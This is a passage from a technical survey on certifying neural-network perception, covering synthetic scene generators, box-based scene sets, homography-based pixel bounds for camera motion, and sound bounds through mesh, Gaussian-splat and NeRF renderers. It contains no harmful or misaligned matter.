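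The training scenes come from a grammar, a set of rules in which one object gives rise to others. A table may produce several place settings, each place setting a plate and cutlery, and the plate some food. The program draws the number of objects and their poses at random and handles each branch separately, so food from one place setting may end up inside a cup from another. It therefore has to check for such conflicts and reject the affected scenes. On a machine with 192 processors, this produced about 60,000 valid scenes a day in the worst case. Pfaff and colleagues collected 44.8 million scenes, with up to 125 objects each but only 46 different object models.

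The network trained on these scenes is a diffusion model. During training, the program adds random noise to the objects' positions, orientations and identities, and the network learns to undo it. To make a new scene, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly for 1,000 steps. An object's identity can be "empty", which lets the number of objects vary. The network treats the objects as an unordered set, so the order in which they are listed makes no difference.

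Three methods steer the model towards particular kinds of scene. One is reinforcement learning, which continues training with a reward. Pfaff and colleagues rewarded a high object count, and the model learned to fill a shelf with more objects than the training maximum of 23. When the count neared the maximum the model allowed, the crowded shelves no longer resembled the training data.

The user can also specify part of the scene, either with a text prompt or by fixing some objects while the model generates the rest. Scenes generated from text prompts contained the requested number or types of objects 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. The model can also keep every object's identity and sample new poses, which is the setting closest to the example of the tin and the mug.

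The last method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds the scene in stages. After each stage, the program marks empty slots, overlapping objects and objects that move too far in a 0.1-second simulation. The model then regenerates the marked objects in several ways, and the search mostly explores the more promising branches. On a table of dim sum steamers, the best of three ordinary samples contained 21 physically feasible objects. The search reached the maximum of 34 after 313 iterations.

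Even a model trained only on feasible scenes can produce small overlaps or unsupported objects. The pipeline therefore corrects each scene in two steps. The projection step looks for the smallest movement that removes all overlaps. If $p_0$ contains the generated positions and $p$ the corrected ones, it solves

$$\min_{p}\; \|p - p_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(i,j) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every pair } i \ne j$$

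Projection does not change the objects' orientations. If the model places the tin and the mug with their centres 6 cm apart, projection moves each 1.5 cm outwards. The program then loads the scene into Drake, a physics simulator, and lets unstable objects settle under gravity. Projection has to come first because deep overlaps cause huge contact forces, which can throw objects across the room.

Projection makes scenes with touching objects more common, because it turns every overlapping placement into one where the objects just touch. If a generator placed the tin and the mug uniformly at random, they would be just touching in about 13% of scenes after projection, but almost never before it.

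Pfaff and colleagues measured a median total overlap before correction of 0.02 cm on living-room shelves and 6.31 cm in cluttered restaurants, which contain about 61 objects on average. They say projection guarantees zero overlap, but this depends on the solver finding a solution, and they report that the solver may fail in complex scenes. They do not report what share of objects is stable in the finished scenes.

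### Three generators from 2026

Newer systems start with a language model, which can suggest suitable objects for almost any description but places them poorly. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for tabletop layouts, about 25% of object pairs collided. Three generators from 2026 correct such layouts in different ways.

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents based on a vision-language model. One proposes changes to a room, another criticises them, and the third decides whether to continue. The system creates three-dimensional models of most objects on demand instead of taking them from a fixed library of 46 shapes. It then applies the same projection and settling in Drake as Steerable Scene Generation.

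In PhyScensis, the language model writes relations such as "the fork is left of the plate" or "the cup is on the book", and a solver looks for positions that satisfy them. For stacks, the solver searches a grid, usually with 1 cm cells, for free places that pass the centre-of-mass test. A physics engine then lets all the objects drop, and the program keeps those that hardly move. If no arrangement works, the language model receives a description of the problem and tries again.

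STABLE replaces the solver with a trained network. The language model first proposes the objects needed for a task, then adds background objects in later stages. After each stage, the network shifts the objects and turns them about the vertical axis. Its training penalises overlaps between objects and gaps beneath them. When Luo and colleagues removed the penalty for gaps, 9.8% of objects floated.

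The table gives each group's measurements of its own finished scenes.

| Generator | Correction | Collisions | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneSmith, rooms | Projection, then Drake | 1.2% | 95.6% of objects stable |
| SceneSmith, houses | Projection, then Drake | 0.9% | 79.8% of objects stable |
| PhyScensis | Solver and physics engine | No rate reported | Objects move 0.003 on average when released |
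| STABLE | Trained network | 0% of object pairs | 0% of objects floating |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the scenes and measures differ. SceneSmith's results are the most informative about stability, since they come from simulating rooms with 71 objects on average. In the same evaluation, earlier systems had collision rates of 3% to 29%, and 8% to 61% of their objects were stable. However, the same simulator, Drake, both settles SceneSmith's objects and measures their stability, so a different simulator might give a lower figure. The remaining overlaps are 3.8 mm deep on average, or about 3 pixels for the running example's camera. Houses contain 214 objects on average, of which 79.8% are stable and about 43 are not.

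PhyScensis works in metres, so its objects apparently move about 3 mm. Scattering objects at random free positions without stacking them gave almost the same value, 0.004. The PhyScensis result is therefore impressive mainly because its scenes contain stacks.

STABLE's zeros come from geometric measurements, so a tin that touches the table but has its centre beyond the edge does not count as floating, though it would fall. The training penalties also do not guarantee that every new layout will be collision-free. But the corrector seems more dependable than projection in crowded scenes. Luo and colleagues tested both methods on layouts with increasing numbers of collisions. The projection solver, allowed 50,000 iterations, found collision-free layouts only when there were at most about 20 collisions to begin with, while the corrector handled up to 40.

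### From sampled scenes to sets

A certificate applies to every scene in $\Theta$. A generator produces scenes one at a time, some kinds more often than others, so it defines a probability distribution but does not specify which scenes belong to $\Theta$.

Defining $\Theta$ from the generator's output is difficult. A diffusion model starts from unbounded noise, so before correction almost any arrangement has some tiny chance of appearing, and the set of everything the generator can produce is too broad. Keeping only arrangements above some probability density would require computing that density after projection and settling, which is hard because many different raw layouts end up as the same corrected scene. A verifier could also track a set of noise values through the process, but it would have to compute bounds through 1,000 steps of a network with 88 million parameters, then through a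 solver and a simulator, and those bounds would probably be too loose to use.

A more practical method is to sample scenes and put a small box around each. For the tin and the mug, letting each of the four coordinates vary by ±5 mm gives boxes 1 cm wide, and it takes 2.56 million of them to fill the full range. Boxes around 10,000 sampled scenes cover at most 0.4% of it. Even 2.56 million boxes cover only about 63% if the samples are uniformly random, because many overlap, while the same number in a regular grid covers everything. Sampling works better when the scenes are concentrated. If each coordinate varies by only 5 cm in practice, 625 boxes are enough to fill the region.

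Boxes around samples can also contain impossible scenes. If the tin and the mug touch, as they often do after projection, about half of the placements in a 1 cm box around the scene overlap. To avoid this, the box can shrink to fit the gap. When the gap between the objects is $d$ and each coordinate may vary by $r$ in either direction, the relative position changes by at most $2\sqrt{2}\,r$. No overlap can occur if

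$$r \le \frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

With the centres 15 cm apart, the gap is 6 cm and $r$ can be at most 2.1 cm. If the objects touch, $r$ is zero and the box shrinks to a single scene. This method therefore leaves out the neighbourhood of scenes in which objects touch or nearly touch, and such scenes are common in clutter.

Stability needs its own check. Wang and colleagues estimate it by making small random changes to an object's position, orientation, mass, centre of mass and friction, then simulating each altered version. If $y_j$ is 1 when version $j$ falls and 0 when it stays up, the estimated probability of failure is

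$$p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, y_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where the weight $w_j$ is larger for smaller changes. PhyScensis can deliberately build stacks that collapse under more than 90% of the sampled changes, and a box around such a stack would mostly contain scenes in which it falls. A low estimate, like any result from sampled trials, does not prove that every arrangement in the box is stable.

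Instead of many small boxes, one large box can enclose all the samples. It stretches from the smallest to the largest observed value of each coordinate, so it fills the gaps between samples. If the $n$ samples are independent and the scene has $k$ parameters, the chance that the next scene from the same generator falls outside the box is at most

$$\frac{2k}{n+1}$$

This holds because a new scene falls outside the box only if it sets a new minimum or maximum for one of the $k$ parameters, and each of these $2k$ events has a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$. With four parameters and 1,000 samples, the probability of falling outside is at most 0.8%, averaged over repeated draws of the samples. The rare scenes outside may still be the difficult ones, such as a mug at the edge of the table. Like any box, this one also includes the impossible scenes in which the tin and the mug overlap.

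Sampling is sometimes unnecessary because the generator's rules already contain the ranges. If a grammar rule places the mug uniformly within 3 cm of a given point along each axis, those limits can go straight into $\Theta$. A normal distribution has no limits, so someone has to choose them. Cutting four independent coordinates at three standard deviations leaves out about 1.1% of scenes. A grammar with optional objects also needs a separate set for each combination of objects, such as a table with the mug and a table without it.

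After the proof, the generator can also help measure how much the certificate covers. The verifier divides the permitted range into cells, as before, and records which ones it could certify. Fresh samples from the generator then show how often its scenes fall in those cells. If 9,700 out of 10,000 do, the certificate covers about 97% of the scenes this generator produces, even if the certified cells make up a much smaller part of the range. The other 3% remain unproved. The percentage changes if somebody steers the generator towards more clutter, and it may also differ on real tables. Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based scenes may not capture the variety of real environments, and they suggest adding real scenes, possibly reconstructed from photographs.

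## Bounding the images from camera motion over flat surfaces

Given a set of permitted scenes, a verifier needs bounds on every pixel that hold in all of them. These bounds are easiest to compute when a camera moves in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign, a runway or a bare table. A formula then maps each pixel of the new image to the place in an existing photograph that shows the same point on the surface, so the verifier doesn't need a renderer. The method grew out of work on rotated, shifted and rescaled images.

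### Rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures

In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) asked whether a network gives a picture the same label after every permitted shift, rescaling or change of brightness. They wrote the network and the changes as one mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each whole-pixel shift had its own yes-or-no variable, and a solver searched for a shift that changed the label. Interpolating between pixels would have needed too many such variables, so they covered fractional shifts by letting the pixel values vary within a small norm ball. They tested 100 handwritten MNIST digits with shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis. The solver finished 63 cases within its 200-second limit and found none robust.

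There are only 49 such whole-pixel shifts, so running the network on all 49 pictures would show whether any changes the label. An angle can take infinitely many values, so bounds are necessary. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bounded each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. In their worked example, a digit turns by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians. They sampled one pixel at five angles $\phi$ and fitted the line $1.07 - 0.90\phi$ below the sampled values. The line can rise above the true curve between samples, but a search with a guaranteed error showed that it does so by at most 0.10. Lowering the line by that amount gives $0.97 - 0.90\phi$, which is a sound lower bound at every angle in the range.

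Their system, DeepG, certified 87.8% of the correctly classified MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, while interval bounds certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, the figures were 77.0% and zero. Training also mattered, since DeepG certified only 12.0% of digits for these shifts when the network was trained ordinarily. In the earlier example of two pixels with brightnesses $\theta$ and $3-\theta$, linear bounds are exact, so a verifier can prove the limit of 4.5 without cutting the range into cells.

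Mohapatra and colleagues (2020) instead expressed the transformation as extra layers in front of the network, so that an ordinary verifier could handle both. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that this gives looser bounds with standard verifiers. Balunović and colleagues had also tried bounding each operation separately, which certified 14% of images for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, compared with 90% when they bounded the whole transformation at once.

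Batten and colleagues replaced the single line on each side of the curve with piecewise bounds, using the highest of several lines below it and the lowest of several lines above it. For a convolutional network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, this raised the share of 50 digits certified from 20% to 48%. The advantage nearly disappears when the range is cut into small cells. With 3-degree cells and the same verifier, single lines certified 90.8% of digits and piecewise bounds certified 92.9%.

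Smaller cells may therefore help more than more elaborate bounds, provided each cell takes little computation. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's repeated optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 98% of images in 0.40 seconds each, using single lines and 1-degree cells. For the piecewise method with 6-degree cells, they quote published figures of 91% and 28.3 seconds, but those come from a machine without a graphics processor.

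*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduces an even faster verifier that can run during training, making the resulting networks easier to certify. It is less useful for networks trained in other ways. When Cohen and colleagues tested it on one such network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it certified at most 23% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, however small they made the cells, while their own method certified 65%.

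### From one camera position to another

Rotating a picture about its centre has the same effect as rolling the camera about its viewing axis. Turning the camera sideways (yaw) or up and down (pitch) also changes the perspective. Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise method to these movements.

Take a point $X$ on a flat surface, in the coordinates of the first camera. The surface has a normal vector $n$ and an offset $d$ such that $n^\top X + d = 0$ for all its points. In the coordinates of the moved camera, the same point is at $RX + t$, where the matrix $R$ describes the rotation and the vector $t$ the displacement. Since $-n^\top X/d$ equals 1 everywhere on the surface, multiplying $t$ by it changes nothing:

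$$RX + t = \left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\right)X$$

The unknown depth of the point has dropped out. Adding the matrices $K_0$ and $K$, which convert directions into pixel positions for the two cameras, gives the homography, the map from one view of the plane to the other:

$$H = K\left(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^\top\right)K_0^{-1}$$

Multiplying a pixel position, written as $(u_0, v_0, 1)$, by $H$ and dividing the result by its third component gives the pixel's new position. If a flat label faces the camera from 1 m away, moving the camera 1 cm to the right shifts every point in the label's image 8 pixels to the left, as in the running example.

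To build the new image, the program works backwards. For each pixel $(u,v)$, it applies $H^{-1}$ to find the source position $(u_0,v_0)$ in the original photograph. If only the yaw angle $\psi$ changes, the source position is

$$u_0 = x_c + f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}, \qquad v_0 = y_c + f\,\frac{v-y_c}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(x_c,y_c)$ is the image centre. With a focal length of 800 pixels and a yaw of 1 degree, the source position at the centre shifts by 14.0 pixels. For a pixel 200 pixels to the right, it shifts by 14.9. If that pixel is also 100 pixels below the centre, its source lies about half a pixel lower than it does. Shifting the whole picture by 14 pixels would therefore be wrong by almost a pixel at the side, enough to change a value at the tin's edge by more than half of the brightness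 scale.

Source positions rarely fall exactly on a pixel, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. At the centre, the source is 13.96 pixels to the side. If pixel 13 shows the table, with a brightness of 0.2, and pixel 14 shows the tin, with a brightness of 0.8, the new pixel's brightness is $0.04 \cdot 0.2 + 0.96 \cdot 0.8$, or about 0.78.

### A sound bound for one pixel

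Suppose the yaw can be anything from 0 to 1 degree. The centre pixel's source position then moves across almost 14 pixels of the photograph. Suppose also that the photograph is as dark as the table (0.2) up to 6 pixels from the centre and as bright as the tin (0.8) from 7 pixels on. As the yaw increases, the centre pixel's value stays at 0.2 until 0.43 degrees, rises to 0.8 by about 0.50 degrees and then stays there.

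To find a lower bound, the program samples a few angles and fits the line that stays at or below the sampled values with the smallest average gap to them. With samples at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 degree, the best line is $0.8\psi$, with $\psi$ in degrees. This line touches the curve at 0.25 and 1 degree, but it is not a valid bound because at 0.43 degrees its value is 0.34, while the pixel's value is 0.2.

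The remaining task is to find the largest overshoot without checking every angle. Let $J(\psi)$ be the line minus the pixel's value. If $J$ can't change by more than $L$ per degree, then between two angles $a$ and $b$ it satisfies

$$J(\psi) \le \frac{J(a)+J(b)}{2} + \frac{L\,(b-a)}{2}$$

The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep a function can be. Durand and colleagues bound it by adding the steepness of the line, whose slope is $w$, to that of the pixel value:

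$$L = |w| + \max\left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial u}\right| \max\left|\frac{\partial u_0}{\partial \psi}\right| + \max\left|\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}\right| \max\left|\frac{\partial v_0}{\partial \psi}\right|$$

Here $I$ is the interpolated brightness of the photograph. In the example, the line's slope is 0.8 per degree, the brightness changes by at most 0.6 per pixel, and the source moves 14.0 pixels per degree horizontally and 0 vertically. These values give $L \approx 9.2$ per degree.

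Between 0.25 and 0.5 degrees, the formula only shows that the overshoot is below about 0.96, so the program halves the interval and repeats the calculation. It drops any piece whose limit is no more than a set margin above the largest overshoot found so far. With a margin of 0.01, the pieces near 0.43 degrees end up about 0.002 degrees wide. The largest overshoot is 0.144, and lowering the line by that plus the margin gives $0.8\psi - 0.154$, a sound lower bound for every yaw in the range. An upper bound follows in the same way.

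This guarantee holds only if $L$ is large enough. Without the term $|w|$, $L$ in the example would be 8.4 instead of 9.2, and the program could drop a piece that contains a larger overshoot. In April 2026, Durand and colleagues added this term, and another missing from the interpolation, to code based on that of Batten and colleagues. They do not report whether they recomputed the certified shares. Cohen and colleagues also take their Lipschitz constants from the earlier code, so the term may be missing there too.

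### When the denominator approaches zero

In both yaw formulas, the denominator $f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi$ can reach zero. For the pixel 200 pixels to the right, it does so at a yaw of about 76 degrees. That pixel's ray points 14 degrees to the right of the camera's axis, so after the turn it points exactly 90 degrees away from the original viewing direction. A flat photograph contains nothing at that angle, and the source position goes to infinity.

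The bound becomes useless well before the critical angle. At zero yaw, this pixel's source moves by about 15 pixels per degree. At 70 degrees it moves by about 1,300 pixels per degree, and at 75 degrees by about 49,000. $L$ grows in proportion and has no finite value at the critical angle. Durand and colleagues therefore require the permitted range to exclude that angle for every pixel. In their tests the critical angles were between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the small turns they certified.

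Displacements also have critical values. Suppose a camera looks horizontally from 0.5 m above the table, and a pixel 200 rows below the image centre shows a point on the table 2 m ahead. If the camera has moved back 2 m since taking the original photograph, that point was directly below it then and can't be in that photograph. If the camera's centre lies in the plane, $d = 0$ and the homography does not exist.

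### Speed and results on benchmark networks

Durand and colleagues compared their program with their own version of the earlier piecewise method. They used rotations within the picture because the earlier method doesn't support perspective changes. On CIFAR-10 images with a range of 5 degrees, their program cut the average time per image from 910 to 99 seconds (89%) and the area between the bounds by 1%. With a range of 20 degrees, it cut the time by 40% and the area by 7%.

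They then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. The table gives the percentage of images for which they proved that the label stays correct. Each row allows only one kind of movement, from zero up to the stated limit.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
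| Yaw, 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The distances depend on the camera's assumed height above the plane. Moving sideways by 1 m slants the picture twice as much from a height of 5 m as from 10 m, and an image of a handwritten digit has no natural camera height. The angles are easier to interpret, but they too depend on a focal length that Durand and colleagues had to estimate.

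They say the shares are higher for roll and sideways movement because these movements only rotate or slant the picture, and training often includes such changes. This explanation is incomplete, since vertical movement only stretches the picture in their model but still has a much lower share on CIFAR-10.

Some of the low shares may come from loose bounds rather than fragile networks. The verifier, VENUS, can determine exactly whether a network is robust over the set of images it receives, but each pixel in that set can still vary independently between its two linear bounds. For the traffic signs, 178 runs timed out without an answer.

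On MNIST, the share of images certified for yaw falls from 76% with a 1-degree range to 25% with 5 degrees and zero with 10. Splitting the 5-degree range into five 1-degree cells would help, but it could certify at most 76% of the images, because an image must be certified for the first degree to be certified for all five. Exceeding 76% would require finer cells, tighter bounds or a more robust network.

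Computing the pixel bounds can take longer than running the verifier. For CIFAR-10, whose images have only 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, computing the bounds took 1,859 seconds on average and verification took 41. At the same time per value, a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels would take about two days. The formulas of Cohen and colleagues might shorten this considerably, since they require only sampled pixel values and a Lipschitz constant, but the group tested them only on rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

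### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a small network to detect whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft, which would help the pilot decide whether to continue the landing. The images came from LARD, a collection of landing-approach pictures, and were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels so that the verifier could handle them. The researchers labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it covered less than one. They left out the cases in between, which were probably the hardest.

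The classifier labelled 594 test images correctly and 62 incorrectly. Durand and colleagues drew the images for verification from the 594. They could certify 16% of the drawn images for camera displacements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The classifier's training had included randomly rotated, shifted and distorted images, but no method designed to make it provably robust.

These image changes are very small. If the running example's camera takes a picture 640 pixels wide and a program reduces it to 32, a yaw of 1 degree shifts the centre by 0.7 pixels. In the same reduced image, a sideways displacement of 10 cm shifts a runway marking 100 m away by 0.04 pixels. Such a displacement is unlikely to change the label in 84% of cases, so loose bounds or time limits may account for some of the failures.

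### Depth, occlusion and the edge of the picture

When the camera changes position, the homography is exact only for points on the chosen plane. Points at other depths shift by different amounts, an effect called parallax. If the camera moves 1 cm sideways, a flat label 1 m away shifts by 8 pixels, but a mug 20 cm behind it shifts by 6.7 pixels. Applying the label's homography to the whole picture therefore misplaces the mug's edges by 1.3 pixels. A 1 mm movement misplaces them by 0.13 pixels, which can change an edge pixel's value by 0.08, or 20/255. A certificate based on those images would not cover the images the camera records. The same error occurs in runway pictures, where the sky and any buildings are off the ground plane.

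A displaced camera may also see part of the mug that the label used to hide, and no formula can recover those pixels from the original photograph. Durand and colleagues assume that nothing blocks the surface and that parallax is negligible. One homography for the whole picture is also wrong if the tin slides while the camera and table stay still, because only the tin's pixels move. For scenes with depth, *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) computes pixel bounds from a dense cloud of measured 3D points. Hu, Zhao and other co-authors have also used randomised smoothing to obtain statistical guarantees against camera movement.

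Pure rotation is an exception. With $t = 0$, the plane disappears from the formula, leaving $H = KRK^{-1}$. The map from old to new pixel positions is exact for any scene, including a mug behind a tin, because turning a camera about its optical centre does not change which objects hide others. Real mounts usually turn the camera about some other point. If that point is 5 cm behind the optical centre, a 1-degree turn also moves the camera sideways by 0.9 mm, and the parallax between the label and the mug is about 0.12 pixels.

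Even an exact rotation brings new parts of the scene into view. In a picture 640 pixels wide, a yaw of 1 degree exposes a strip about 16 pixels wide along one edge. The program has to fill this strip, for example with black or with a mirror image of the neighbouring pixels. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% with mirrored filling. Neither filling matches what a real camera would see there, so the certificate applies to a real turned camera only if the program crops the strip away or separately bounds its possible contents.

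## Bounding the images of a three-dimensional scene

A single homography cannot describe a scene whose objects are at different depths and can hide one another. The image model must instead be a renderer, a program that computes each pixel from a description of the objects, and a sound bound must hold through every step of that program.

The steps for bounding the images depend on how the scene is stored. A triangle mesh represents surfaces as flat triangles. Gaussian splats represent the scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that returns the colour and density at any point in space. Software can fit both splats and NeRFs to ordinary photographs of a place.

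### Interval images of triangle meshes

To draw a mesh, the renderer projects the corners of each triangle onto the image and finds the pixels whose centres lie inside. It computes the colour and depth at each of these pixels from the values at the corners. If several triangles cover a pixel, the nearest one determines its colour.

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, used a simplified renderer in which the shape drawn for a triangle depends only on which pixel each corner falls in, so the camera can move slightly without changing the image. In the running example, a corner 1 m away can stay in the same pixel for up to 1.25 mm of sideways movement. If the camera positions are divided into regions so that the image is the same throughout each region, running the network once per region covers every position exactly.

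However, the number of regions grows quickly. When the camera slides 10 mm sideways, each corner 1 m away crosses about 8 pixel boundaries, so a scene with 10,000 corners can produce about 80,000 different images from this movement alone. The group's basic algorithm worked in scenes with around 100 triangles.

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) handles larger scenes by giving up exactness. An interval image stores a lower and an upper bound on red, green and blue at every pixel. For each triangle, the program finds all the images of that triangle alone. There are at most about 25 of these for the 10 mm slide, because a triangle has only three corners. The program merges them into a colour interval and a depth interval for each pixel, with an infinite depth wherever the triangle does not cover the pixel.

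It then combines the triangles at each pixel. It finds the smallest upper depth bound of any triangle and discards every triangle whose lower depth bound is greater than that. The pixel's colour interval covers all the colours of the remaining triangles. This is sound because the triangle nearest in the true scene is no deeper than any other, so its lower bound cannot exceed another triangle's upper bound and the program never discards it.

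Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle in front of a green one on a white background. At one pixel, the red triangle is always visible at a depth of 10 to 10.5, while the green one is never nearer than 20, so the program discards the green triangle and the pixel is certainly red. At a pixel near the red triangle's edge, the red triangle is visible from only some camera positions, so its depth interval extends to infinity and the program keeps the green triangle. The pixel may be red, green or white. Since red is (255, 0, 0), green is (0, 255, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255), each of the three channels ranges from 0 to 255. The interval image therefore also allows blue and black at this pixel, though neither colour occurs in the scene.

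Habeeb and colleagues used these images to check a vehicle's route. For each interval image, they used α,β-CROWN to determine which steering directions the network could output. The method worked on scenes containing tens of thousands of edges. They kept the scene and the camera's direction fixed and varied only the camera's position. The method could probably also handle a moving tin if the tin's triangles were given a different range of displacements from the table's, because the argument about depths would still hold.

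### How splats and radiance fields produce a pixel

A Gaussian splat is densest at its centre and fades outwards like a bell curve. It has a centre, an opacity $o$, a colour $c$ and a covariance matrix that describes its size, shape and orientation. A model of a toy bulldozer in the experiments below consists of about 43,500 splats.

The renderer first converts each splat to the camera's coordinates and projects it onto the image, where it becomes an ellipse with centre $\mu$ and a 2 by 2 covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its effective opacity at pixel $u$ is

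$$a = o \cdot \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(u-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)\right)$$

The renderer then sorts the splats from front to back and adds up their colours:

$$C = \sum_i a_i\,c_i \prod_{j<i}(1-a_j)$$

The product is the share of light that gets past everything in front of splat $i$. Suppose a splat on the tin has an effective opacity of 0.8 and a brightness of 0.8, and the part of the table behind it is opaque and has a brightness of 0.2. The pixel's brightness is then $0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.68$.

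A NeRF uses the same sum. For each pixel, the renderer takes $N$ points along the line of sight, up to a maximum distance $L$, and evaluates the network at each. It then converts each density $o_i$ to an opacity $a_i = 1 - \exp(-o_i L/N)$. The renderer doesn't need to sort the points because they are already in order of distance.

*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes sound bounds on both kinds of image. The user specifies a range for the camera's pose or for parameters of the scene. The program uses the bound-propagation method CROWN to pass linear bounds through each step of the renderer, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. CROWN already handles additions, multiplications and exponentials, but matrix inversion, sorting and the long products of transparencies needed new methods.

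### Bounding the matrix inverse

The effective opacity depends on $\Sigma^{-1}$. The textbook formula for the inverse divides by the determinant, and if the bounds on the determinant come close to zero, the quotient can become enormous. Ji and colleagues instead start from the inverse of one fixed reference matrix $X_0$, such as the one in the middle of the range, and correct it with a series. With $E = -(X - X_0)X_0^{-1}$, the inverse of any matrix $X$ in the range is

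$$X^{-1} = X_0^{-1}\left(I + E + E^2 + \dots + E^k\right) + \text{remainder}, \qquad \|\text{remainder}\| \le \|X_0^{-1}\|\,\frac{\|E\|^{k+1}}{1-\|E\|}$$

The series contains only additions and multiplications, and the remainder shrinks as $k$ grows. For an ordinary number between 0.8 and 1.2 and a reference of 1, $\|E\|$ is at most 0.2, so the remainder is at most 0.01 for $k = 2$ and less than one millionth for $k = 8$.

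In the paper's example, each entry of a 2 by 2 matrix varies within its own interval. The textbook formula gives bounds on the inverse with a total width of 1.22, and the series reduces that width to 0.70. Sampling gives 0.66, so the series bounds are only slightly loose.

The series converges only if $\|E\|$ is below 1, so the program has to split any range that is too wide to meet this condition. Long, thin splats are a problem even in small ranges because their matrices are almost impossible to invert. In an earlier paper, also titled *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a splat whose covariance entries vary by less than 0.004, while one entry of the computed inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9. They retrained the scene with a penalty on thin splats, which made the bounds much tighter. The penalty changes the image model to make it easier to verify, and may make it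 worse for scenes with sharp edges or flat surfaces, where thin splats are useful.

### Occlusion without sorting

If the camera or an object can move, each splat's depth becomes an interval, and overlapping intervals leave the splats' order uncertain. Ji and colleagues show this effect with two white splats whose effective opacities at a pixel are 0.8 and 0.5. Their depths are $x$ and $x+1$, for $x$ between −1 and 1, so the first splat is always one unit nearer.

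Interval arithmetic does not track this. It gives the depths as $[-1, 1]$ and $[0, 2]$, which overlap, so either splat might be in front. The opacities of the front splat, $a_{(1)}$, and the one behind it, $a_{(2)}$, can then each be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and the transparency $1 - a_{(1)}$ anything from 0.2 to 0.5. The brightness $a_{(1)} + (1 - a_{(1)})\,a_{(2)}$ is therefore at least $0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$ and at most $0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 1.2$, which is brighter than white.

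The new method leaves the splats in their original order and compares them in pairs. The indicator $\text{Ind}(z)$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so $\text{Ind}(d_i - d_j)$ is 1 when splat $j$ is in front of splat $i$:

$$C = \sum_i a_i\,c_i \prod_j \left(1 - a_j \cdot \text{Ind}(d_i - d_j)\right)$$

In the example, the unknown $x$ cancels out of both differences. $\text{Ind}(d_1 - d_2) = \text{Ind}(-1) = 0$, so nothing dims the first splat, and $\text{Ind}(d_2 - d_1) = \text{Ind}(1) = 1$, so the first splat dims the second. The brightness is exactly $0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.5 = 0.9$.

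The order doesn't matter here because both splats are white. With the second splat in front, the brightness would be $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.8$, again 0.9. The whole width of the interval from 0.6 to 1.2 comes from combinations that cannot occur, such as the same splat being in both places. If the splats have different colours, changing their order changes the pixel. With a black second splat, the brightness is 0.8 when the white splat is in front and 0.4 when the black one is, so a sound bound for a range that includes both orders must contain both values.

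In real scenes the indicators must also be bounded, so the result is usually not exact. Li and colleagues consider one pixel in a scene with a red, a green and a blue splat, whose coordinates can each vary by ±0.3. Their upper bound on red is 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with indicators, while the highest sampled value is 0.574.

The indicator formula matches the sorted one only if no two splats have exactly the same depth. In a tie, both indicators are 0 and neither splat dims the other, so the example would give 1.3 instead of 0.9. Exact ties should be rare in a scene fitted to photographs. The number of comparisons is a bigger problem in practice, because 10,000 splats need 100 million of them for every pixel. The program therefore divides the image into small tiles and processes the splats in batches.

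### Adding up colour from back to front

When the order is known, the remaining difficulty is that the same opacities appear in many terms of the sum. If a program bounds each term separately, the first opacity can be high in one term and low in the next. Ji and colleagues avoid most of this by rewriting the sum in nested form:

$$C = a_1c_1 + (1-a_1)\Big(a_2c_2 + (1-a_2)\big(a_3c_3 + \dots\big)\Big)$$

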